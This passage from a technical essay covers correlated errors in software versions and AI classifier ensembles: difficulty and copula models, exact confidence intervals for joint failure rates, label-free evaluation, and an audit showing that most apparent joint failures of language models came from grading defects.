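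A shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain this, because every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the faults show how programmers working independently can make the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification asked them to compare the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points are also on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another,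 but whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest a selection effect, in which compilers and tests catch the idiosyncratic mistakes and leave the common ones. This selection effect matters for classifiers too, because developers fix the errors their test sets reveal, and many developers use the same test sets.

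The programmers were students, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications, and that it does not show N-version programming to be useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that the question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce.

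Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, applied the difficulty model to these data. Averaged over the 27 programs, a single version fails on 700 inputs per million. A majority vote of three versions fails on 36.7 per million, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail on about 1.5 per million, so assuming independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of 25. Lee and Eckhardt add that their precise estimates apply to this set of programs, and that a new set of programmers could give considerably different ones.

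### From pairs to larger groups

In the previous section's example, three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful messages and each pair misses 4% together. Those figures alone allow β to be anywhere from 0 to 4%. The range is much narrower if shared difficulty is the only source of dependence and is the same for all three classifiers.

The narrowing follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any two quantities X and Y, the square of the mean of XY is at most the mean of X² times the mean of Y². Taking X = √θ and Y = θ√θ gives

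(mean of θ²)² ≤ (mean of θ) × (mean of θ³), so β ≥ c²/e = 0.04²/0.1 = 1.6%.

For the upper limit, take X = √(1 − θ) and Y = θ√(1 − θ):

Since (e − c)² ≤ (1 − e) × (c − β), β is at most c − (e − c)²/(1 − e) = 4% − 0.4% = 3.6%.

Once one classifier has missed a message, a second misses it with probability 4%/10%, or 40%. After two misses the message is likely to be harder still, so a third classifier misses it with a probability of at least 40%. The lower limit on β is therefore 40% of 4%, or 1.6%. A majority vote of the three has an error rate of 12% − 2β, which now lies between 4.8% and 8.8%. This shows that the vote beats a single classifier whatever the distribution of difficulty, which the pairwise rates alone could not establish.

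Each limit corresponds to one particular distribution. β is 1.6% if a quarter of the messages have difficulty 40% and no classifier misses the rest. It is 3.6% under a common shock, in which all classifiers miss the same 3.57% of messages and err independently with probability 6.67% on each of the others. The common shock is still a difficulty model, since a common-mode failure is an input with θ = 1.

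Between these extremes one has to choose a shape for θ. A convenient choice is the beta distribution (no relation to the joint failure rate β), a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and the error correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). In the example a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, which puts most messages near difficulty zero and leaves a thin tail of very hard ones. The joint failure rate is then a product with one factor per member:

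β = (0.2/2) × (1.2/3) × (2.2/4) × … = 10% × 40% × 55% × …

Each factor is the probability that the next member fails, given that all the earlier members have failed. The first three factors multiply to β = 2.2%. The fourth is 64%, and the tenth is 84%. Under the lower extreme, every factor after the first is 40%. Under the common shock, the third is 90% and the fourth is 99%, because a message on which three classifiers fail is almost certainly one on which they all fail.

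These choices matter little for three members but a great deal for ten. The table also includes the Gaussian and Clayton copulas, which need more explanation. Every row except independence and the last one matches both the 10% error rate and the 4% co-error rate.

| Model | β, two members | β, three | β, ten | β, one hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% | practically 0% |
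| A quarter of inputs at 40%, the rest at 0 | 4% | 1.6% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| Beta-distributed difficulty | 4% | 2.2% | 0.31% | 0.005% |
| Clayton copula | 4% | 2.2% | 0.35% | 0.009% |
| Gaussian copula, tetrachoric correlation 0.61 | 4% | 2.3% | 0.44% | 0.03% |
| Common shock | 4% | 3.6% | 3.57% | 3.57% |
| Gaussian copula, Pearson correlation inserted by mistake | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.02% | – |

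Suppose a developer has measured every pair of classifiers exactly and is right that shared difficulty is the only source of dependence. The rate at which all ten classifiers miss a harmful message could still differ by a factor of more than a thousand, from one in 38,000 to one in 28.

The models can be checked against the 27 programs, where the average pair failed together on 13 tests per million and the average group of three on 1.1. Under shared difficulty, programs with the same error rate and pair rate could have a three-way rate anywhere from 0.24 to 12.5 per million. The beta model, a smooth curve fitted to the pairs, predicts 0.46, less than half the observed rate. The common shock model predicts 12.5, which is much further off. It also implies that all 27 programs should have failed together on about 12 of the million tests, but no more than eight failed on any one test.

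### The Gaussian copula and its correlation

A copula combines separate distributions into a joint one, and the Gaussian copula does this with the bell curve. Credit-risk analysts have used it widely. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* applies it to the errors of language models.

The single-factor version assigns each member j a hidden score on each input,

Z_j = √ρₜ · U + √(1 − ρₜ) · ξ_j,

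where U is common to all members and ξ_j belongs to member j alone. U and all the ξ's are independent standard normal variables, so each score is standard normal too, and any two scores have correlation ρₜ. Member j errs when its score falls below a threshold τ_j, chosen to give the right error rate. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is −1.28.

This is again a difficulty model, because everything the members share is in U. Write Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For members with the same threshold τ, the difficulty of an input with common factor U is

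θ(U) = Φ( (τ − √ρₜ · U) / √(1 − ρₜ) ),

and β is the average of θ(U)^m over the bell curve of U. If the members have different error rates, one multiplies their separate θ's before averaging. In the example, difficulty is 2% for an ordinary input (U = 0), 68% at U = −2 and 96% at U = −3. It never quite reaches 100%.

Setting ρₜ to the tetrachoric correlation fits the model to the measured co-error rate. For error rates of 10% and a co-error rate of 4%, this correlation is about 0.61. The Pearson correlation of the same two error records is 0.33, because reducing a continuous score to "right" or "wrong" loses most of the information about how closely the scores move together.

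It is easy to put the Pearson figure into the formula by mistake, since both it and ρₜ are called "error correlation". Setting ρₜ = 0.33 gives a pairwise co-error rate of 2.3% instead of 4%, so the model no longer matches the data it was supposed to fit. The error grows with the size of the group. For ten members, the prediction drops from 0.44% to 0.02%, so a comparison with a measured β would be off by a factor of more than twenty because of the wrong scale alone. In Chen's June 2026 data on mathematics questions, the same mistake would have turned an apparent 2.5-fold shortfall into a 32-fold one, and Chen excluded that calibration for this reason. Comparing the model's co-error rate for a pair with the measured rate reveals the mistake.

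The evidence in favour of the copula comes from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, which tested twelve language models on 8,366 true-or-false items made from medical exam questions. The study fitted a tetrachoric correlation to each of the 66 pairs of models, with an average of 0.55, and simulated errors from the resulting copula. The simulation closely reproduced how often a given number of models failed on the same item, including how rarely nine or more did. This supports the copula because the fitting guaranteed a match only for pairs, not for larger groups. However, the evidence covers only twelve models and one kind of question, the simulation was compared with the data it was fitted to, and the match was judged from a chart.

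### What happens as the ensemble grows

Chen proved in the June paper that a copula fitted to pairs can go badly wrong in a large ensemble. The proof supposes that the true errors follow a common shock. A share π of inputs defeats everyone, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability a. Then

β(m) = π + (1 − π) · a^m.

A single-factor Gaussian copula fitted to the same error rate and co-error rate is exactly right for two models, because β is then the co-error rate. As the number of models m grows, a^m shrinks towards zero and the true β approaches π, but the copula's prediction falls to zero. That prediction is the average of θ(U)^m over U. The difficulty θ(U) is below 1 for any value of U, so θ(U)^m shrinks towards zero as m grows. Because θ(U)^m never exceeds 1, its average also goes to zero, by dominated convergence. The ratio of the true rate to the predicted one therefore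 grows without limit. In the example, it is 1 for two models, 1.6 for three, 8 for ten and about 130 for a hundred.

Chen also claims, correctly, that beyond some ensemble size the ratio rises with every added model, but one step in the argument is wrong. Chen assumes that the copula's β eventually shrinks by a fixed factor below 1 with each new model. In fact that factor gradually rises towards 1, because as models are added, the inputs on which they all fail are increasingly those with difficulty close to 100%. The ratio still rises eventually because the common shock's β levels off much faster.

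The main proof requires only that θ < 1, so it holds for the beta model as well as the Gaussian one. In any model of shared difficulty, as the ensemble grows, β tends to the share of inputs whose difficulty is exactly 1. Anyone who fits a Gaussian copula or a beta distribution assumes that this share is zero, and no amount of pairwise data will correct that assumption.

The theorem is about a limit, though, and real ensembles are finite. If 3.57% of inputs had a difficulty of 99% instead of 100%, ten members would still all fail on about nine tenths of them, and the two cases would be hard to tell apart. The joint failure rate of ten members therefore depends mainly on how many inputs have a difficulty close to 100%. That number matters less for three members, since every model in the table that fits the pairs gives a joint failure rate between 1.6% and 3.6%.

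The Gaussian copula's shortfall might seem to come from a well-known weakness, zero tail dependence. Consider the probability that one hidden score is in its lowest 1% when another is in its own lowest 1%. As the cutoff shrinks to 0.1% and further toward zero, this probability falls to zero under a Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1. Under a Clayton copula, which ties low scores together more tightly, it approaches a positive value, so one might expect a Clayton copula to reproduce the effect of a common shock.

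Chen rejects this explanation, and the running example shows why. If m scores follow a Clayton copula with parameter δ, all of them fall below their 10% thresholds with probability

β = (m · 0.1^(−δ) − m + 1)^(−1/δ).

A Clayton copula with δ of about 0.62 gives the required 4% for pairs. Its tail dependence is 0.32, compared with zero for the Gaussian copula, but ten members fail together on only 0.35% of inputs, slightly less than under the Gaussian copula. Tail dependence describes what happens as the threshold becomes more extreme, whereas in an ensemble the threshold is fixed and the number of members grows. Like the Gaussian copula, the Clayton copula has no positive share of inputs on which every member fails regardless of how many members there are.

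Chen's June simulations of 53 models show the same contrast. Against two Clayton copulas, with tail dependence of 0.71 and 0.84, the Gaussian prediction was too low by factors of 4.0 and 2.6. The stronger tail dependence gave the smaller error because it also raised the pairwise correlation, which the Gaussian copula does take into account. Against a common shock affecting 5% of inputs, the factor exceeded ten million. (Chen seems to have fitted these runs to the correlation of the 0/1 records, so part of each factor may come from the wrong scale.)

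When models fail together far more often than a properly fitted copula predicts, it is therefore reasonable to suspect a common cause, but the failure rates alone can't identify it. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), which Chen revised in September, reports that 17 mathematics questions in the June data had seemed to defeat every model, but an audit traced all 17 cases to errors in the evaluation. Most were grading defects, such as a reference answer written in a form that no response could match. A faulty answer key can produce the same pattern of joint failures as a weakness shared by all the models, so the two can be distinguished only by reading the questions.

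### When members find different inputs hard

All the models so far assume one scale of difficulty for every member. This is plausible for programs that students wrote from the same specification, or for classifiers trained in the same way on similar data, but less so for a keyword filter combined with two language models.

Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Versions developed by different methods each have their own difficulty function, so the co-error rate of A and B becomes the mean of θ_A · θ_B. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions can fail together less often than independent versions would. They conclude that using diverse methods reduces the probability of several versions failing at once, which is the theoretical case for building an ensemble from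 different kinds of members.

The same generalisation removes the lower limit of 1.6%. Suppose 4% of harmful messages are in a language that A and B can't process, another 4% use slang that A and C don't recognise, and a third 4% hide the harm in a format that B and C can't parse. Each classifier also misses 2% that the other two catch. Every classifier then has an error rate of 10%, every pair misses 4% together, and no message gets past all three. Difficulty explains most of these errors, yet β is zero because no kind of message is hard for all three classifiers.

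Very unequal co-error rates suggest that members don't share a single scale of difficulty. In Knight and Leveson's data, the Virginia program that failed 325 times together with one Irvine program failed only once together with another, about as often as expected under independence. A single scale can't easily explain both figures, but specific faults that some programs share and others lack can. Equal co-error rates don't prove that members share a scale, because the three classifiers in the example above have the same rate for every pair but no common scale.

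## Measuring joint failure directly

Models fitted to the same pairwise data can give joint failure rates for ten classifiers that differ by a factor of a thousand. A developer with labelled inputs can avoid these models by running every classifier on the same inputs and counting the inputs that all of them get wrong. If there are K such inputs out of n, the estimate of β is K/n. This takes almost no extra work beyond the usual accuracy tests, provided the developer keeps each classifier's result on each input and not just its total score. Ten classifiers have 1,023 free pattern shares, but β is only one of them, and estimating it takes no more inputs for ten classifiers than for three.

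### An exact interval for a count

K varies from sample to sample, so the estimate K/n needs a confidence interval. The usual choice for small counts is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the value of β at which K or more joint failures would occur in only 2.5% of samples, and the upper limit is the value at which K or fewer would. For example, five joint failures in 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 0.5% and a 95% interval from 0.16% to 1.16%. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. It therefore contains the true value at least 95% of the time at any sample size.

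If no joint failures are observed, the lower limit is zero. The chance of seeing none in n inputs is (1 − β)^n, and setting this equal to 2.5% gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 330 inputs that is 1.1%. A developer who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/330), or 0.9%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the one-sided formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. The one-sided limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut that *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as the "rule of 3" in drug safety.

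The more familiar methods give a margin of error of zero when K is zero, however small the sample. The normal approximation calculates the margin from K/n, which is then zero. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed inputs, so it can't produce a joint failure if the original sample had none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against both methods for small tests of language models.

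It also points out that test questions are often related, which is a problem for the exact interval too, because the binomial distribution requires independent inputs. Suppose 3,000 test messages consist of 300 originals and nine paraphrases of each, and the classifiers nearly always treat paraphrases alike. The sample then provides little more information than 300 independent messages would. If no joint failures are observed, the upper limit is about 1%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent messages would give.

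The one-sided formula also gives the sample size for a planned test. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 inputs without a joint failure, which is log(0.05)/log(0.999) rounded up. The test needs about 4,700 inputs if one joint failure occurs and about 6,300 if two do. An ensemble that only just meets the target will usually fail such a test. Even an ensemble with a true β of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of no joint failures in 2,995 inputs, compared with 74% for one with a true β of 0.01%.

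If the failures being measured are a safety classifier's misses, all 2,995 inputs have to be harmful messages. If 5% of traffic is harmful, finding that many in a random sample means labelling about 60,000 messages.

### Limiting the gain and limiting the risk

No selection rule can have accuracy above 1 − β, but a sample gives only an estimate of β. The sample may happen to contain unusually many joint failures, so a claimed cap on accuracy must use the lower limit of the confidence interval for β. With five joint failures in 1,000 inputs, the lower limit gives a cap of 99.84%, while the observed rate would give 99.5%.

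*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* turns this into a certificate that a developer can calculate before building anything. The cap minus the accuracy of the best single model is the most that any selection rule could add. With no joint failures in 330 inputs, the lower limit is zero and the cap is 100%. The count then gives no reason to rule out a combination, and only the best model's error rate limits the gain.

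Someone worried about risk needs the upper limit on the joint failure rate. If the 330 inputs were harmful messages, a system that flags a message when any member does might still miss 1.1% of such messages. The certificate uses only the lower limit, so it doesn't guarantee safety. With few inputs, the upper limit can be far above the true rate. After 30 inputs without a joint failure, the one-sided limit is about 10%, even for an ensemble that almost never fails.

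### Choosing the best model on the same data

The certificate also needs a limit on the best model's accuracy. The highest score in the sample is likely to overstate that accuracy, because the model that earned it was probably lucky. Suppose each of 67 models is right 97% of the time and they err independently. On 330 questions, the highest score would typically be about 99%. Subtracting that score from the cap would make the possible gain look too small.

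Chen's audited data on 67 models and 330 mathematics questions contain no joint failures, and the best model answered 98.8% of the questions correctly. If Chen had named that model in advance, its four errors would give a lower limit of 96.9% on its accuracy. But Chen chose it using the same data and so applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. Each model's lower limit then has at most a 0.04% (2.5%/67) chance of being wrong, so all 67 limits, including the best model's, hold together at least 97.5% of the time. The correction lowers the best model's limit to 95.2%. The certificate therefore can't rule out a gain of 4.8 percentage points from always picking a correct model, although the observed gain is only 1.2 points.

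The correction works however strongly the models' errors depend on each other. A developer can avoid needing it by choosing the best model on one set of inputs and measuring its accuracy on another.

Subtracting one limit from another also wastes information when there are joint failures. The largest possible gain over a model named in advance is exactly the share of inputs on which it is wrong and some other model is right, and this share can be measured directly. Suppose the model is wrong on 40 of 1,000 inputs, and every model is wrong on 30 of those. The upper limit on its error rate is 5.4% and the lower limit on β is 2.0%, so the certificate limits the gain to 3.4 points. Some other model is right on the remaining ten inputs, and the exact upper limit for ten in 1,000 is 1.8%.

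Choosing the ensemble raises the same problem, because twenty classifiers form 1,140 groups of three, and some group may show no joint failures by luck. To certify that the chosen group's joint failure rate is at most 0.1%, using the same data used to choose it, the developer needs about 10,000 inputs without a joint failure instead of 3,000.

### Wrong labels that look like common causes

All these intervals take the labels to be correct. If a binary label is wrong, right and wrong answers change places, so an input that every member classified correctly looks like a joint failure. Let ε be the share of wrong labels and s the share of inputs on which all members are right. If labelling errors occur at random, then

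observed β = (1 − ε) × true β + ε × s.

Suppose the true β is 0.1%, 1% of labels are wrong, and all members are right on 85% of inputs. The observed β is then 0.099% + 0.85%, or about 0.95%, and roughly nine in ten apparent joint failures are labelling errors. In a test of 3,000 inputs, a developer would see about 28 apparent joint failures, only three of them real. A larger test would estimate the observed β more precisely but would not remove the bias from labelling errors.

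The same labels distort an ordinary error rate much less. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of inputs would appear to be wrong on 5.9%. The distortion is larger for the joint failure rate because joint failures are rare, while the inputs that a wrong label can turn into apparent joint failures are common. The distortion of β also grows as the members improve, since s rises.

When there are many possible answers, the imitation of a common shock can be perfect. Adding more models would never have removed the apparent failures that came from reference answers such as "x=5" and "864 inches²" in Chen's June data. (With two labels, the imitation weakens as the ensemble grows, because a member that is truly wrong on a mislabelled input gets counted as right.)

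Such defects are common in difficult tests. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) report a manual review of 4,428 olympiad mathematics problems. The reviewers edited 14.6% of the problems and tagged 5.6% as unsuitable for automatic checking against a single answer. One problem was to find the perimeter of a figure that was not included. GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing, and the grading model marked this as wrong. Any other model that pointed out the omission would presumably have been marked wrong too.

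The grading model, Omni-Judge, was a second source of error. Ballon and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5 mini and had mathematicians examine 100 of the cases where the two disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Fourteen cases had a faulty problem or reference answer. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. The two graders disagreed most on the hardest problems. Genuine joint failures are likely to be concentrated there too, so subtracting an average rate of labelling error would not correct β.

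The remedy is to read every case that all members appear to get wrong. This is feasible because there are few such cases, 28 out of 3,000 inputs in the example. If the review confirms three, the 95% interval for the joint failure rate runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. The reviewers should not know the classifiers' verdicts, since someone hoping for a low β may be too ready to blame the label. OpenAI used a related method to audit SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Its pipeline reviewed models' attempts and failures to flag probable flaws in the evaluation.

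Reading the all-wrong cases misses labelling errors that match the members' errors, which make a real joint failure look like a unanimous success. Random labelling errors hide only 1% of joint failures this way, but labels from a language model with the same weaknesses as the classifiers could hide most of them. Reading a random sample of the apparent successes is therefore worthwhile too.

### Evaluation without labels

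Deployed classifiers produce far more verdicts than anyone can label, and their agreements and disagreements contain some information about their errors. Two classifiers with two possible labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2c.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) attributes these agreement equations to Platanios and colleagues. The agreement rate can be measured without labels, but the two error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the co-error rate c cannot. If errors are independent, c = e₁e₂, and the agreement rates of three pairs are enough to find three error rates.

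Corrada-Emmanuel objects that this solution is wrong, because classifiers can err independently on each label but not overall. If half of all messages are harmful, and two classifiers each miss 20% of those independently and never raise a false alarm, each has an error rate of 10%. Their co-error rate is 2%, but the solution assumes it is 1%, the product of their error rates. The objection holds whenever both classifiers' miss rates differ from their false alarm rates.

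*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the shares of messages that produce each of the eight vote patterns of three classifiers. These shares add up to 1, so they give seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns: the share of harmful messages, three miss rates and three false alarm rates. If the classifiers' errors are independent among harmful messages and among harmless ones, the equations have exactly two solutions, the true one and one with the two labels swapped. For example, if 5% of messages are harmful and each classifier catches 90% of them with a 2% false alarm rate, the swapped solution has 95% harmful messages, a catch rate of 2% and a false alarm rate of 90%. A few labelled messages would show which solution is right.

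The following table shows the first case for 100,000 messages. An observer without labels sees only the last column, but can break down the middle two rows by which members flagged the message.

| Members that flag | Harmful messages | Acceptable messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 89,413 | 89,418 |
| One | 135 | 5,474 | 5,609 |
| Two | 1,215 | 112 | 1,327 |
| Three | 3,645 | 1 | 3,646 |

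Solving the equations for these votes correctly gives a 10% miss rate for each classifier, and therefore a joint miss rate of 0.1%. Now suppose that 1,000 of the 89,413 acceptable messages in the first row are actually harmful, and all three classifiers missed them. The votes don't change, so the equations still give a joint miss rate of 0.1%. But all three classifiers now miss the same 1,005 of 6,000 harmful messages, so the true joint miss rate is about 17%.

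*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* proposes a check on the independence assumption. The share of harmful messages in a finite sample must be a ratio of whole numbers, so if the solution contains a square root that doesn't simplify to such a ratio, the errors can't be independent. The check detects many kinds of dependence, but not the 1,000 hidden messages, because the votes are exactly those of independent classifiers. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also conjecture that if all four trios among four classifiers yield consistent solutions, the errors have no pairwise or three-way correlations. This is false as stated, because the same relabelling leaves all four solutions consistent but makes the errors correlated.

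Another method checks for logical contradictions without assuming that classifiers err independently. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) requires each classifier to be right on more than half the items with each label, and tests whether all the classifiers could meet that requirement given their outputs. Suppose one classifier flags 90 of 100 messages as harmful and another flags 10. The first can meet the requirement only if more than 80 messages are harmful, and the second only if fewer than 20 are. At least one must be failing, whatever the true labels are. The paper acknowledges that the alarm detects nothing if all the classifiers fail in the same way.

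Labels can fill this gap, and an observer can use the votes to choose which messages to label. When there are only two classes, classifiers that are all wrong must all agree, so any joint miss is among the messages that no classifier flagged. In the example with 1,000 hidden messages, about 1.1% of the 89,418 unflagged messages are harmful. A random sample of 300 unflagged messages would have a 97% chance of including at least one harmful message, and labeling the sample would then expose a failure that no analysis of the votes could find.

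Certifying a very low joint miss rate this way takes many more labels. If 3,000 labelled messages from the unflagged group are all acceptable, up to 0.1% of that group, or about 89 messages, could still be harmful. That is nearly 2% of the roughly 5,000 harmful messages in the traffic. Lowering that limit to 0.1% of the harmful messages, or five messages, would take about 54,000 labels. Joint false alarms take fewer labels to check, because they can only be among the 3,646 messages that every classifier flagged. If 300 labelled messages from this group are all harmful, at most about 36 joint false alarms remain among some 95,000 acceptable messages.

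### When the inputs change

The joint failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the classifiers. An exact confidence interval accounts for random variation between samples of the same traffic, but not for changes in the traffic or differences between a benchmark and the messages users actually send.

Suppose three classifiers all fail on harmful messages in one particular language, which makes up 0.02% of harmful traffic. A test of 3,000 harmful messages will more likely than not contain none in that language, and the result may well be enough to certify a β below 0.1%. If the service then opens in a new country and the language's share rises to 5%, β will be at least 5%, even though the classifiers haven't changed. The old labels can't reveal this increase, and the new votes may look like a rise in acceptable messages.

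A developer who knows which kinds of input are likely to become more common can measure joint failures on each kind separately and recalculate β for the new mix. This requires enough labelled examples of each kind, about 300 with no joint failures to bound the joint failure rate below 1%. To catch unforeseen changes, the developer has to keep labelling new random samples of unanimous verdicts. These samples describe only past traffic, and an attacker who searches for messages that get past every member can make the next week's traffic quite different.

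## How often today's models fail together

Public leaderboards test hundreds of language models on the same questions, so much of the data for counting joint failures already exists. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two leaderboards to study how the errors of more than 350 models overlap, and they remark that such comparisons are surprisingly rare. They compared models in pairs. Counts of the questions that every model in a group gets wrong are harder to find, and the best-known count largely failed an audit.

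### Pairs that choose the same wrong answer

The first leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second, Stanford's Helm, supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Kim and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

For the multiple-choice questions, the measure is how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer, out of the questions both got wrong. The pairwise co-error rate instead measures how often both are wrong. Two models that are seldom wrong together may still give the same wrong answer whenever they are. With only two labels, as in most safety classifiers, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the first measure would be 100% for every pair.

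Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, chance agreement is 12.7% and the average was 42.3%. Every pair there exceeded chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 Helm questions (about 22%) and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

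A regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the Helm questions they both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, where having the same base architecture adds another 7.6. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rises from 60% to about 74% on Helm and by five points on Hugging Face.

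Better models don't necessarily fail together more often, even though they are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They have fewer errors to share, and two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions can both be wrong on at most 5%. The questions may partly explain why their wrong answers match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although one may be closer to the truth, and better models may therefore choose it more often. Mislabelled questions would have a similar effect, because they make up a larger part of the apparent shared errors when the models make few real ones.

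Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. A joint failure rate measured with such a key would therefore be too low.

The résumé experiment comes closest to counting an event that involves the whole group. In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest, and Kim and colleagues calculated the share of applicants whom no firm interviewed. If 20 firms ranked people at random, that share would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, it was around 20%. If all the firms used the same model, it would be 75%. (A rejection is not an error, since some applicants may suit none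 of the jobs, so the 20% is not a joint failure rate.)

Before today's models existed, researchers worried that models with shared components would produce correlated outputs. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study of this idea, *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues. The regression by Kim and colleagues supports the idea, but shared components explain little of the agreement. Most of the 60% agreement on Helm remains when the two models come from different companies.

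### Chen's counts before and after the audit

Chen counted joint failures directly in 67 chat models from 21 providers, all available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Chen left out variants built purely for extended reasoning. The main test was MATH-500, a set of free-response mathematics problems, and Chen had answers from all 67 models for 330 of the problems.

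In June 2026 Chen reported that all 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 questions, a β of 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. This looked like a real example of something mathematically possible, a group of questions that every model gets wrong but that pairwise correlations don't reveal. The underestimate also grew with the number of models, as expected. When Chen drew random subsets of the models, a simpler copula with a single common factor was right for two models but too low by a factor of 2.5 for all 67.

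Other June results also showed models failing together. On MATH-Hard, a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 13. Eighteen models tried 63 problems from programming competitions, and all of them failed the same five, a β of 7.9%.

Chen's June results include tests on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of 130 questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. Chen then removed the options, had 18 models answer in their own words, and asked a panel of five language models to compare each answer with the reference. All 18 models were wrong on ten of the 79 questions with complete results, a β of 12.7%. Chen concluded that the answer format, not the subject, determined whether models failed together.

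A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a one in four chance of being right. If 52 models guessed independently, they would all be wrong on about three questions in ten million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide gaps in knowledge that every model shares. Free-response questions remove most lucky guesses.

The September audit overturned nearly all these counts. The audited figures below come from *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*.

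| Test | Questions on which every model failed, June | The same, audited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 (4.4%) | none |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | none |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 of 54 screened questions |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 0 of 54 screened questions |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answer | 1 of 124 (0.8%) | 1 of 124, judged ambiguous |

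On MATH-500, 16 of the 17 cases came from defective grading and the other from a truncated answer. These errors also affected many other questions. The best model scored 83.6% in the June data, so every model had at least 54 answers marked wrong. In the audited data the best model has four marked wrong, so at least 50 of its answers changed from wrong to right.

Grading mistakes also affected the programming result. Some programming problems have several valid outputs, but the grader accepted only one and failed models that printed another. Chen had tried to exclude problems with broken tests by keeping only those whose published solution passed. This filter missed the mistakes because the published solution prints the output that the grader accepts. With special checkers for these problems, at least one model solves each competition-programming problem.

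Chen found that the five judges in the free-response test agreed well, with a kappa between 0.73 and 0.92 for each pair. Some questions defeated all 18 models however Chen combined the judges' verdicts. In June there were ten such questions by majority vote, 19 if all five judges had to accept an answer, and three if one was enough. These checks don't test whether the questions can be answered as written. A model asked "Which of these compounds is the most acidic?" can't answer without seeing the compounds, so even perfect judges will mark every reply wrong. According to *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*, models could not have answered most of the ten questions without their answer options.

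Before collecting new data for the repeat of this experiment, Chen set a rule for selecting questions that make sense without answer options, which left 54 questions. Accuracy was similar in the multiple-choice and free-response formats, and the models never all failed on the same question in either format. But if a free-response answer counts as right only when all five judges accept it, the models all fail on the same four questions.

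Only one case remained, a question from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test that the models had to answer directly. Raters working blind judged the question ambiguous, so even this may not be a genuine joint failure.

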